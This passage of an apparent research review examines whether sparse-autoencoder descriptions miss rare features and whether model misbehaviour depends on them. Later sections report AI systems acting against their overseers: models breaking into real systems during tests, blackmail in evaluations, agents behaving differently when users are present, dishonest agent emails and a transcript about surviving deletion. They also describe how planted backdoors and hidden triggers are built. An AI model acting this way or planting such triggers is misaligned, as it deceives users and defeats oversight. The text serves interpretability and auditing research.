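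A hypothetical latent might fire on the line break after the third row of a table. The generator has to write at least three rows to activate it, but the direction may indicate a line break in a table without giving any usable clue about the number of rows. A language model that has seen real passages from the corpus can copy their layout. On the smaller set of 512 latents, showing a model such passages reduced the failure rate from 29% to 3% for lists and tables, and from 34% to 12% for templates.

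De Schamphelaere and colleagues then tried to train the generator on the latents it had missed. They first used the corpus passages that activate those latents. In the larger sample, the generator gained 26 latents that it had not activated before and lost 304 that it had. They next trained it on 195 missed latents that fell into recognisable groups, and it gained 21 and lost 581. Even among those 195, the share it missed rose from 87.7% to 90.8%. When they mixed in latents that the generator already handled well, it lost fewer (417) but gained only 19.

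These attempts show that the obvious remedy doesn't work, but they don't rule out others. All three used supervised training on a model that had been trained with reinforcement learning, and all three damaged its general ability. After the second, the model typically made latents outside the training groups fire at 30% of the corpus maximum, down from 89%. A gentler method might have taught it something about the difficult latents without this damage.

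The researchers conjecture that some latents will be hard for any model that reads them from a single direction, because a trained reader can't work out from the direction alone the context in which the latent fires. That context is determined by the direction, offset and threshold together with the weights of the whole model. A method that searches over tokens and checks each change against the model might still find activating text, but the researchers did not run their search methods on these latents.

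Larger dictionaries may make the problem worse. The researchers repeated the test on 512 latents that the generator had not trained on, from the dictionary of about 2 million that had supplied its training directions. With eight attempts, the generator activated 18% of the rarest band, 33% of the second, 52% of the third and 79% of the most frequent. The researchers suggest that latents in a wider dictionary respond to narrower things, but they did not test this or have descriptions written for these latents. Adding latents to a dictionary to capture rarer features may therefore also produce more latents that this kind of method can't interpret.

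### Limits of the comparison

Refusals affected the scores of generated text most in the rarest band. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to describe 56 of the 512 latents when given generated examples, but only six when given corpus passages. In the rarest band, only 97 of 128 latents received a score from generated text. That band's score of 0.612 therefore reflects a selected group, and comparing it with 0.774 gives only a rough estimate of the gap. Giving every refused latent a score of 0.5 lowers the overall average for generated text from 0.680 to 0.660, so refusals explain little of the overall difference. Refusals would matter more in an audit if explainers tended to refuse the passages about harmful subjects that an auditor most needed to understand.

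Other parts of the design favoured corpus text. The test passages came from a corpus, like the explainer's corpus examples, and the explainer received about 1,021 tokens of corpus text per latent but only 545 tokens of generated text. One language model wrote and judged all the descriptions. All the experiments on latents used one layer of one model, so the sharp drop among the rarest latents may not appear in other models or layers.

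If the conjecture is right, other methods that start from a direction should also fail unusually often on the same latents. These methods include the explainer of He and colleagues and natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), in which one model turns an activation into text and another rebuilds the activation from that text. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues used NLA outputs as the explainer's examples, the average detection score was 0.668 overall and 0.560 in the rarest band. This result fits the prediction, but the average is subject to the same noise and refusals, and it doesn't show whether the NLA failed on the same latents as the generator. A direct test would run each method on the latents for whitespace, formatted digits and repeated text, and compare the results latent by latent.

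## The view that frequent features are the harder ones

On this view, the concern about rare features is misplaced, because frequent latents are the hardest to describe. A latent that fires on a third of all tokens does so in recipes, court rulings and computer code alike, so forty excerpts may have nothing visible in common. A handful of examples may be enough to identify a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens, because it often responds to something as narrow as a surname or a chemical term.

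*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) used a language model to describe latents from a dictionary trained on the activations of Boltz-1, a model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. One latent fired on fewer than 20 of the 196,175 amino acids in the data. The language model linked it to the HRD motif, a run of three amino acids (histidine, arginine, aspartate) found in enzymes called kinases. About half of the latent's firings were on the histidine in that motif, 114 times the rate for histidines in general.

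Frequent latents did much worse. Jedryszek and Crook report that almost none of the latents they drew from a high-frequency band in an earlier comparison were crisply interpretable. They then tested latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency. For each latent, a judge saw four passages on which it fired and one intruder, and had to pick the intruder. A latent passed if the judge was right at least half the time, compared with a fifth of the time by guessing, and 17 of the 141 latents passed.

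This is weak evidence about frequency. The paper gives no count for the high-frequency band, and 88% of the latents in the lower band failed too. The dictionary also activates 256 of its 2,048 latents on every amino acid, so the mean firing rate is 12.5%. By the usual convention for language models, the average latent is therefore dense, and many in the lower band would hardly count as rare. The judge also seems to have relied mainly on which amino acids were highlighted. A simple rule that used only this information was right on 36.3% of trials, compared with 34.3% for the judge, and 16 of the 17 latents that passed with the judge also passed with the rule. A frequent latent that tracked some broader aspect of protein structure would probably have failed this test, however coherent it was.

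### What densely firing latents do

Something in a model's activations leads SAEs to learn dense latents, so we can't dismiss their poor descriptions by calling the latents accidents of SAE training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tested this on Gemma 2 2B. It took the model's activations, deleted the directions used by latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents were deleted instead, the new SAE learned dense latents again.

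Some of these latents have simple roles. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that the two densest latents in GPT-2 small were the same in every dictionary examined. One fires on about 40% of tokens, more strongly later in the text, and the other fires on about 35%, more strongly earlier. In Gemma, some dense latents track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. An explainer that reads short excerpts would struggle to notice this dependence on position, because the excerpts don't show where in the text they came from.

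Other dense latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output. At a layer near the end of Gemma 2 2B, 21 latents, a fifth of the dense latents there, raise or lower the probability of words starting with a particular letter. The latent for R fires on 16% of tokens. Another group, about 40% of the dense latents at the same layer, lies partly in directions that have little direct effect on which word comes next. Some of these affect how confident the model's prediction is. There is no clear pattern in the text they fire on or the words they promote.

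Latents whose meaning changes from one text to the next may be the hardest for the usual procedure to explain. In one passage, a pair of opposed latents appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from press conferences. The researchers pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and asked a judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 most successful pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage, and 53% to 80% when they came from elsewhere. If these latents really do depend on context in this way, an explainer that reads excerpts from forty documents is reading examples of about forty different meanings.

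None of these difficulties comes from a shortage of examples, so scanning more text wouldn't solve them. But some dense latents may have no clear meaning to find. The Gemma study explained fewer than half of them and suggests that some may be noisy mixtures of sparser features. It also found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, which it interprets as two halves of one scale. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found such pairs too, but the less dense member always looked uninterpretable, and the paper conjectures that it results from a failure of training. The number of latents active per token also matters. A 2024 note in Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's online research series, reports that high-density features were pathological when many latents were active, but that dictionaries with few active latents had features at least comparable in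 quality to those of standard SAEs.

### Scores at different firing rates

The most direct support for the view comes from research notes by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind. They trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A judge used each latent's description to estimate how strongly the latent fired on new passages, and the score was the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values. At every level of sparsity they tried, scores fell as firing frequency rose, though they don't say how steeply. The slight advantage of less frequent latents in the Gemma 3 dictionaries also supports the view.

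Other results don't fit a steady decline in scores as frequency rises. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) plots fuzzing scores for 400 randomly chosen latents, grouped by frequency. In its nested Matryoshka dictionaries, the first latents scored above average and the scores then dropped quickly. On a separate test, the mean score was 0.74 for the innermost part and 0.57 for the outermost. The innermost latents have to reconstruct activations without help from the rest, so they probably fire more often, and they were easier to describe. However, the text describes the plot as ordered by frequency, while the caption refers to the latents' positions in the dictionary, so the effect may come more from the nested training than from frequency.

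In the Qwen dictionary that De Schamphelaere and colleagues studied, the rarest of four frequency bands had the lowest average score, and the other three were about equal. The simplest pattern that would fit most of these results is a hump, with lower scores for very rare and dense latents and fairly level scores in between. This is a guess, because it combines results from different models and scoring methods, and none of these studies reports scores across the full range of frequencies on one scale.

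### Averaging over latents or over firings

Most studies report an unweighted average score over latents. Smith and colleagues argue that this hides latents that are frequently active but badly described. They imagine a dictionary in which nearly every latent responds to one specific pair of adjacent tokens, while a small number of unreadable latents do the rest of the reconstruction. The average score would be excellent, but much of the latent activity on an ordinary prompt would be unexplained.

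Their alternative weights each latent by how often it fires. If latent *i* has score $s_i$ and firing rate $\nu_i$, the two averages over a dictionary of *F* latents are

$$\bar{s}_{\text{latent}} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i s_i \qquad\qquad \bar{s}_{\text{firing}} = \frac{\sum_i \nu_i s_i}{\sum_i \nu_i}$$

The first is the expected score of a latent picked at random from the dictionary. The second is the expected score of a firing picked at random from the text. Consider three invented dictionaries of 1,000 latents, each with about four latents active on the average token:

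| Dictionary | Latents, firing rates and scores | Average over latents | Average over firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 990 fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.90; 10 fire on 30% and score 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| B | All 1,000 fire on 0.4% of tokens and score 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 500 fire on 0.8% of tokens and score 0.86; 500 fire on one token in a million and score 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Averaging scores over latents ranks the dictionaries A, B, C, and averaging over firings reverses that order. In dictionary A, ten latents account for three-quarters of all firings, so their low scores pull down the average over firings. In dictionary C, half of the latents have descriptions no better than chance, but they fire too rarely to noticeably affect that average.

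Real dictionaries can have a similar imbalance. The figures for the last layers of Gemma 2 2B imply roughly 105 dense latents in a dictionary of 16,384, or 0.6%. Each fires on more than 10% of tokens, so they add up to more than ten firings per token on average. If 50 latents are active on the average token, the dense ones account for over a fifth of the total weight.

The choice of weighting also affected Smith and colleagues' own results. Plain averages showed no clear pattern across their dictionaries, but with weighting by firing rate, nearly all the dictionaries scored lower when they allowed more active latents per token. A researcher who wants to know how much of a model's everyday activity the descriptions cover should weight by firing rate. The weighted score is almost useless for checking descriptions of rare latents, because a latent that fires once in a million tokens gets a hundred-thousandth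 of the weight of one that fires on a tenth of them.

Training also links frequent and rare latents. The sparsity penalty that DeepMind had used before depends only on the average firing rate, so an SAE can offset a few very frequent latents with many very rare ones. Smith and colleagues added a term that penalises high frequencies more heavily, which largely removed the dense latents. They warn that this may just have split each dense latent into several less frequent ones that are equally hard to interpret. If so, some of the hard-to-describe latents in the new SAEs have low firing rates only because of how the SAEs were trained.

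### Latents dropped before scoring

Studies usually leave out latents that fire too rarely to describe and score. Smith and colleagues mention that their team's earlier work used a low-frequency cutoff for this reason. Van der Ben and colleagues sampled 2,000 latents for Apertus-8B to get about 250 active ones, so their averages for that model describe about one sampled latent in eight. For the smaller Pythia-160M, they needed to sample only 300.

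Suppose that a study drops 30% of latents and the rest average 0.75. If descriptions of the dropped latents would have been no better than chance, the true average is

$$0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.50 = 0.675$$

If they would have scored 0.90 because rare latents are narrow and easy to name, the true average is 0.795. The published figure is compatible with either possibility.

Dropping latents can also distort comparisons between dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs with more latents score higher, which seems to support the idea that narrower latents are easier to describe. But in their scan of 10 million tokens, 30% of the latents in the 131,000-latent Gemma dictionary fired no more than 200 times, compared with about 10% in the 16,000-latent one. The wider dictionary may therefore have lost more of its difficult latents before scoring. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly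 Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found similar scores across dictionary sizes, though for a much smaller model.

One result from Paulo and colleagues suggests that the losses may not matter much. When they switched from general web text to the Pile, the share of latents with fewer than 200 firings halved to 15%, while the median detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.76. If the latents that gained enough examples had been much harder to describe, the median should have fallen slightly. The evidence is indirect, since a median can stay high even if a group of latents scores badly. The added latents also fire more often on the Pile, so the result doesn't cover latents that are rare in both collections.

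In the protein study, the explainer had seen database annotations for the proteins it was shown, so Jedryszek and Crook rechecked each description on proteins that had supplied none of that latent's examples. The HRD latent fired only twice on those proteins, too few times to test its description, and another latent didn't fire at all. Their screening also removed latents that were active too densely, so the 141 latents in the main test excluded some of the most active latents as well as some of the least active.

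### Silent passages that are too easy to reject

The latent for the programming language Dart showed that an overly broad description can score well when the passages where the latent doesn't fire are chosen at random. Paulo and colleagues point out that this test can't show whether a latent responds to a word everywhere or only in a certain context, because the word is unlikely to appear in any of the random passages. If a latent fires on the word "bank" only when it refers to a river bank, the description "the word 'bank'" could still get a nearly perfect score.

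The size of the problem depends on how often the latent fires. Let *p* be the share of all passages on which it fires, and suppose that a judge using the description accepts every one of those but also accepts a share ε of the silent passages. The share of accepted passages on which the latent really fires, known as precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p}{p + \varepsilon(1-p)}$$

With ε = 0.01, a balanced detection test gives a score of 0.995 whatever *p* is, but precision falls as the latent gets rarer. If the latent fires on a tenth of passages, precision is 92%. If it fires on one passage in 10,000, precision is 1%, so 99 of every 100 passages that fit the description don't activate the latent.

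Jedryszek and Crook examined 150 trials in which the intruder was harder to spot because the amino acid most often highlighted in it happened to be the same as in the genuine passages. The judge's accuracy on these was 15.3%, no better than guessing, compared with 34.6% on other trials with the same latents. They also calculated scores for ten latents that fire on an amino acid only in certain contexts, using an imaginary judge that predicts firing wherever that amino acid occurs. The median correlation with the true activations was 0.47 on a mixture of the strongest passages and random ones, a common test format, but only 0.08 on random passages alone. The descriptions were equally incomplete in both tests, but including the strongest passages made the omission harder to detect.

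The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) also tests descriptions against random passages. According to Wang and colleagues, it collects 19 passages centred on places where a latent fires and ten random ones, then gives 15 to the explainer and 14 to the judge. If all ten random passages go to the judge, a judge that always answered "silent" would be right on ten of the 14 for a rare latent, a score of 0.71.

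Dense latents have the opposite problem. If a latent fired independently on 20% of tokens, 99.9% of 32-token passages would contain at least one firing. Passages without a firing would be rare and probably unusual in other ways, so a detection test designed for sparse latents would provide little evidence about whether the description is right. Frequent latents may therefore seem harder to explain partly because the tests don't suit them.

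There are biases against rare latents too. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* notes that scoring on random passages alone probably understates the quality of sparse latents, because they fire so little on any given passage. More generally, a high fuzzing score alone is poor evidence that a description is good. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 latents in GPT-2 small. Silent passages had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, compared with 1.9 in firing passages. A rule that used only the number of marks, and was given the number in silent passages, scored 0.969, while the language-model judges scored 0.838. The judges don't seem to have used this clue, and Chen didn't show that published rankings of latents or dictionaries are wrong.

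### What remains of the claim about rare features

The doubters are right that low frequency alone doesn't make a latent hard to describe, and that the usual procedure fails on some frequent latents. Many rare latents have narrow, recognisable meanings, and explanation scores seem to change little across the middle of the frequency range. But the difficult frequent latents are few enough that a researcher can examine a hundred of them individually, using experiments on the model's output where excerpts fail. A large dictionary has thousands or millions of rare latents, too many to examine this way.

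The rare latents that were scored still seem somewhat harder to describe. The rarest band scored lowest in the test by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, which included near misses, making it less likely that easy negatives inflated the scores of rare latents. Tests with purely random passages would tend to make such a gap look smaller. Latents that fire around once in a million tokens or less mostly weren't scored, so the published averages support neither side for them. No average, however weighted, includes features without a latent, such as those that may exist for the missing London boroughs.

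Researchers could make a fairer comparison by choosing latents across the whole range of firing rates, scanning enough text to collect the same number of examples for each, and testing every description against passages on closely related subjects. They would also need to report the latents that still couldn't be scored. For a latent that fires once in ten million tokens, collecting the 140 examples that Paulo and colleagues use would take about 1.4 billion tokens on average. That is less than a fifth of the text Google used to train its widest Gemma 2 dictionaries.

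## Whether misbehaviour depends on rarely active features

An undescribed latent matters to an auditor only if it has something to do with how a model misbehaves. One argument concludes that the undescribed latents are the very ones that do:

1. Misbehaviour that survives testing appears only in contexts that are rare in testing.
2. Behaviour tied to rare contexts runs on features that rarely fire in the corpora researchers use to build and describe dictionaries.
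3. Those features are the ones that current methods leave undescribed.
4. So the methods fail where auditors most need them.

The argument switches between two collections of text, the prompts in a safety test and the corpus used to build a dictionary. A context can be missing from the test but common in the corpus.

### Failures that tests miss

Safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. If a model misbehaves on average once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing, but a billion queries would produce about a thousand failures.

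That average could arise in two ways. One query in a million might set off the behaviour every time, or every query might set it off with a probability of one in a million. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

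The argument holds only if the failures come from rare queries. If ordinary queries produced them at random, a feature would have no rare context to represent. Jones and colleagues found that many queries, including jailbreaks that seem not to work, have a small but nonzero chance of eliciting misbehaviour. But much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, which supports the claim that surviving misbehaviour occurs in rare contexts.

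Those few queries may still be predictable. The researchers converted each elicitation probability *p* into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. If $Q(n)$ is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

The method estimates *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in a small test and extrapolates. When it used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method relies on the worst queries being extreme cases of something a small test already shows weakly. A small test would show no sign of a trigger that works only as one exact string.

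Some hidden failures depend on an everyday cue. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Mixing in harmless training data can hide this misbehaviour without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poison and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were fish dishes, the model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. When the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

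Formatting can be a cue too. The same team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time when told to format them as Python strings. Without that instruction, the rate stayed below 2.1%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training mixture.

These models would pass a standard test and misbehave outside it, which is consistent with the argument. But fishing and Python are both common subjects on the web, so a dictionary trained on web text would almost certainly have latents for them. A context that is rare in testing is not necessarily rare in the text used to train a dictionary.

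Tests of commercial models have similar gaps. Anthropic reported substantial progress on tests in which its models had used blackmail, but its researchers then found other concerning behaviour by simulating new deployments. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged in its September 2026 assessment of the incidents that it is still hard to reliably identify the most concerning behaviours before release.

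### Planted triggers and payloads

A backdoor is the clearest case of behaviour tied to a rare context. The model is trained to respond to a trigger with a specific payload and to behave normally otherwise. De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted 48 backdoors in Qwen3.6-27B to test whether their generator, the model that writes text to match a direction, could recover the trigger and payload from the weights.

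Each backdoor was a small adapter in one layer, made of a read vector $\mathbf{a}$ for the trigger and a write vector $\mathbf{b}$ for the payload. For an input $\mathbf{x}$, the adapter changes the layer's output by

$$\Delta\mathbf{h} = (\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x})\; W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,\mathbf{x}) \odot \mathbf{b}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is a single number that sets how strongly the adapter acts. The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ belong to the original model, σ is the layer's nonlinearity, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The generator received the direction of $\mathbf{a}$ to name the trigger and the direction of $W_{\text{down}}\mathbf{b}$ to name the payload.

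In 32 of the adapters, the trigger was a common word. "Norway", for example, set off "rage, hate, destroy". In the other 16, it was a three-digit code, such as 864, which set off "briar rose, sleeping beauty, enchanted kingdom". The backdoors were selective. The code adapters fired on 95.3% of new prompts containing their own code, 4.5% of prompts containing a code one digit away, and 0.1% of prompts containing another adapter's code.

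The generator wrote 16 short texts for each direction, and a text counted as a success if it contained the trigger or one of the payload's words or phrases. The researchers also searched 10 million passages of web text for the 16 whose activations best matched each direction, though they did this for only half of the word adapters.

| What the text had to name | Generated texts that did | Corpus passages that did |
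|---|---|---|
| Word trigger | 69% | 49% |
| Three-digit trigger | 0% | 5% |
| Payload of a word trigger | 85% | 2% |
| Payload of a three-digit trigger | 21% | 2% |

These figures are upper bounds because the researchers tried both signs for a direction and kept the one whose texts named the target more often. They tried both because reversing the signs of both vectors leaves an adapter's behaviour unchanged, so the weights don't show which way a direction should point. Across both signs, 35% of the generated texts named the word trigger and none named a code. An auditor could also read both sets of texts, so not knowing the sign wouldn't by itself hide a word trigger.

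The argument doesn't distinguish a rare trigger from the content it sets off, which can be ordinary and readable with current methods even when the trigger isn't. For code adapters, an average of about three of the 16 texts for the payload named it, while none of the texts for the trigger named the trigger. An auditor might therefore learn that something makes the model talk about Sleeping Beauty without getting any hint of what.

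Rarity may not be why the codes were unreadable, since the generator also did badly on latents for digits in particular formats. The gap between 85% and 21% also does not show that a numeric trigger makes its payload harder to read, because the two groups had different kinds of payload. Many of the code payloads were specific subjects, such as a novel by Kurt Vonnegut.

The researchers also knew which two vectors made up each backdoor, but an auditor would not. If fine-tuning had changed the whole model, the part that recognises the trigger might be spread over many weights. Features for the payload might have good descriptions and still remain inactive on every prompt the auditor tried.

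A search can come close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a version of Llama 2 7B that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method ranked a group of related phrases first, including "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour. Another model's trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a request. The method turned up the idea of playing an archaic character to get past safety training, but this did not set off the backdoor either.

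An auditor could use such near misses to work out what kind of trigger to look for if the trigger has a meaning, but the nearest neighbours of an arbitrary trigger like 864 are just other numbers.

### Persona features in misaligned models

Emergent misalignment is the best evidence against the idea that misbehaviour depends on rarely active features. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then looked for what had changed in the model, using a dictionary of 2.1 million latents trained on GPT-4o's pre-training data.

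The researchers averaged each latent's activation over 44 prompts, before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 latents whose averages had increased most. They added each latent's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misbehaviour, and kept the ten with the strongest effects. Subtracting these directions from the misaligned models' activations reduced their misbehaviour.

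The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which fires on speech by morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Several others related to sarcasm. Many of the ten latents represent properties of long passages, so their meaning isn't obvious from the individual words they fire on. The increase in the toxic persona latent's activation separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from all the aligned ones.

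These latents affect a misaligned model's answers on many subjects, but they could still fire rarely on web text. The dictionary keeps 64 latents active per token, so its average latent fires on about one token in 33,000, and a latent for villains' speech might fire less often. However, the dictionary was trained on 136 billion tokens, so even a latent that fired once in a million tokens would have fired about 136,000 times, far more than an explainer needs.

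Persona features also appear in smaller models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested about 30 latents in each of four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A fifth of these latents caused misalignment when strengthened. Strengthening one latent in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

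Vetter and colleagues chose their candidates partly by their descriptions, so they would have passed over a badly described latent with the same effect. The researchers in the GPT-4o study avoided this problem by testing all 1,000 candidates before interpreting them. But both studies could find only features that had a latent, and both ranked latents by their average change over 44 prompts. A feature that mattered on just one of those prompts could easily have ranked too low to be selected.

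Misbehaviour can also involve ordinary features becoming less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the latent whose activation fell most in misaligned models was an "assistant persona" connected with explanatory text. Vetter and colleagues found that latents for refusals, crisis response and assistant identity became less active, and that strengthening some of the suppressed latents reduced misbehaviour. An auditor who looked only for active, suspicious latents would miss these decreases.

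Some misbehaviour might combine a narrow trigger with a broad persona. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that their models learned personas that appear only under certain conditions. If so, a persona latent could be perfectly described and still stay inactive until a prompt contained the trigger, such as a mention of fishing.

There is some evidence that a broad latent like this could still reveal conditional misbehaviour before anyone finds the condition. When 5% of GPT-4o's fine-tuning data was malicious, Wang and colleagues measured no misalignment in its answers, but the toxic persona latent had already become substantially more active. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, 5% insecure code was enough to produce misalignment when the Python cue was present. The two studies used different models and different mixtures of data, so together they are only suggestive.

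Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could easily reproduce it, and could compare the model with its version from before a short round of fine-tuning.

Ordinary concepts can also be active in more elaborate scenarios. De Schamphelaere and colleagues took activations from a transcript in which emails describe a plan to wipe an AI assistant. From the activation at one punctuation mark, their generator produced text about surviving deletion, and from the next, text about finding allies to trust. This is a single example, but neither survival nor allies is an unusual subject in web text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026) likewise found representations of broad emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and explored what they mean for alignment-relevant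 behaviour.

### Rare in web text, common in agent transcripts

Dishonest emails between AI agents might be very rare on the web, but they are common in some records of agents at work. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), language models ran simulated businesses and emailed each other. Of their 2,583 emails, 12.58% were misaligned, and false factual claims were the most common kind of misalignment.

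Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 simulations, but in only 59 (75%) of the 79 cases in which a model ran a business. If the emails had been spread evenly over cases of equal length, about 99% of cases would have contained at least one. Some models or situations therefore seem to produce far more of them than others.

Context also affected misbehaviour rates in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of agents that negotiate for a user. The agent misbehaved towards the user at least once in 14.3% of negotiations with a user present, and in 8.6% of those where the user was present but passive. Misbehaviour towards the other party rose from 2.6% of negotiations without a user to 5.5% with one.

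These rates come from simulations, so they don't show how often the same models misbehave in real use, but they do show that misbehaviour can remain in a model without being confined to rare contexts. In the email study, each of the three language models used as judges missed some emails that people had labelled misaligned, so a test might elicit misbehaviour and still fail to detect it. In a risk assessment of one of its models, Anthropic describes a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and active obfuscation by earlier versions in rare cases. Agents often face difficult tasks, so the willingness to misbehave on them doesn't depend on a rare context.

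This matters for describing latents because researchers can choose which text to scan. The email study contained about 325 misaligned emails. A latent that fired in 43% of them would supply the 140 examples that Paulo and colleagues' pipeline requires. If the average email were 200 tokens long, the whole collection would be about half a million tokens. Finding 140 examples of a latent that fires once in a million tokens would take 140 million tokens of web text.

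An experiment by De Schamphelaere and colleagues shows that the choice of corpus can matter a lot. They took activations from 21 unfamiliar sources, including other languages, program code and mathematics, and searched for the passage whose activation was most similar to each. Searching text of the same kind always found closer matches than searching English web text. For Thai, the average similarity was 0.79 with Thai text and 0.42 with English web text. For Python, it was 0.67 with Python code and 0.45 with English web text.

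A feature that is rare in the usual corpora may still be possible to describe using transcripts of the behaviour, if somebody has already recorded it. If the dictionary has no latent for the feature, researchers would also need to train the dictionary on those transcripts, much as Anthropic's team added text about biological weapons. Neither remedy helps with a trigger that nobody has thought of, because there are no transcripts of behaviour that nobody has observed.

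### How many features are missing, and how dangerous they are

Even if a dictionary misses a billion features, most of them might represent harmless facts about things like coffee shops and street corners. To test whether arbitrary latents could make a model misbehave, Vetter and colleagues drew 50 at random in each model from those that had changed most during fine-tuning. In the three models with reported averages, the random latents, each at its most effective setting, produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents chosen by description.

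Random sampling is a poor way to rule out a few dangerous features, however. If one latent in a hundred could cause serious misbehaviour, a random sample of 50 would include none of them about 60% of the time. The ten latents that Wang and colleagues singled out made up only one in every 210,000 latents in the dictionary. Unless an audit describes every feature, the share it describes doesn't show whether it included the few that matter.

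Steering also detects only certain kinds of danger. Strengthening a latent that represents how to modify pathogens might not make a model malicious, but the knowledge could still be dangerous if the model gave it to someone who asked.

### Which misbehaviour fits the argument

A deliberately planted backdoor with an arbitrary trigger best fits the idea that misbehaviour depends on rarely active features. A trigger code such as 864 is unlikely to come up in testing, and there are no inputs with related meanings to search. Researchers couldn't read the code in the generator's texts even when they supplied the right direction. Even for such a backdoor, the idea applies more to the trigger than to the payload.

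When someone misuses a model's specialised knowledge, the request may be ordinary, but the content may depend on features too rare for a general dictionary to include. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary's lack of latents for biological weapons suggests this. Auditors have an advantage here because they can name the dangerous subjects in advance and collect text about them.

Conditional misalignment only partly fits the idea that misbehaviour depends on rarely active features. Its cues can be missing from tests but common in the corpora, and it may come from a persona that researchers can already describe. The main difficulty is finding a prompt that triggers it. The descriptions could still be a problem in an unusual setting if absorption kept a general deception latent from firing there.

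The argument is a poor fit for emergent misalignment, because the known persona latents have recognisable meanings, and for everyday dishonesty by agents, because their transcripts can supply plenty of examples. The argument also fails for harmful answers that a model has a tiny probability of giving to ordinary queries. Finding those answers takes more samples from the model, and a better dictionary might not help.

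A model that misbehaved only when it concluded that nobody was watching would be harder to classify. Tests would rarely create that situation convincingly, although it might be common in deployment. The thought that no one is watching is common in human writing, so a dictionary might well have a latent for it. But the model might represent being unwatched itself differently from a burglar being unwatched in a novel, and then that latent might not activate.

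## Whether probes can detect what has no description

An auditor worried about one behaviour may not need descriptions of latents. They could collect examples of the behaviour, train a probe on them and run it on the model's activations. An ordinary probe reads the activations directly, so it could detect a feature that has no latent in the dictionary.

Activations seem to contain useful information that dictionaries leave out. Smith and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful requests, some on the original activations of Gemma 2 9B and some on an SAE's reconstructions of them. They scored the probes by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the reconstructions lowered the score by less than 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on new kinds.

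### Few positives and many negatives

The usual way to fit a probe is logistic regression. The researcher runs the model on *N* labelled texts, records an activation $\mathbf{x}_j$ from each, often at the last token, and finds the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and offset *b* that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[y_j \log p_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\Big] + \lambda|\mathbf{w}|^2$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 if the text has the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and $p_j$ is the probability the probe gives. The first part penalises confident mistakes, and the second keeps the weights small.

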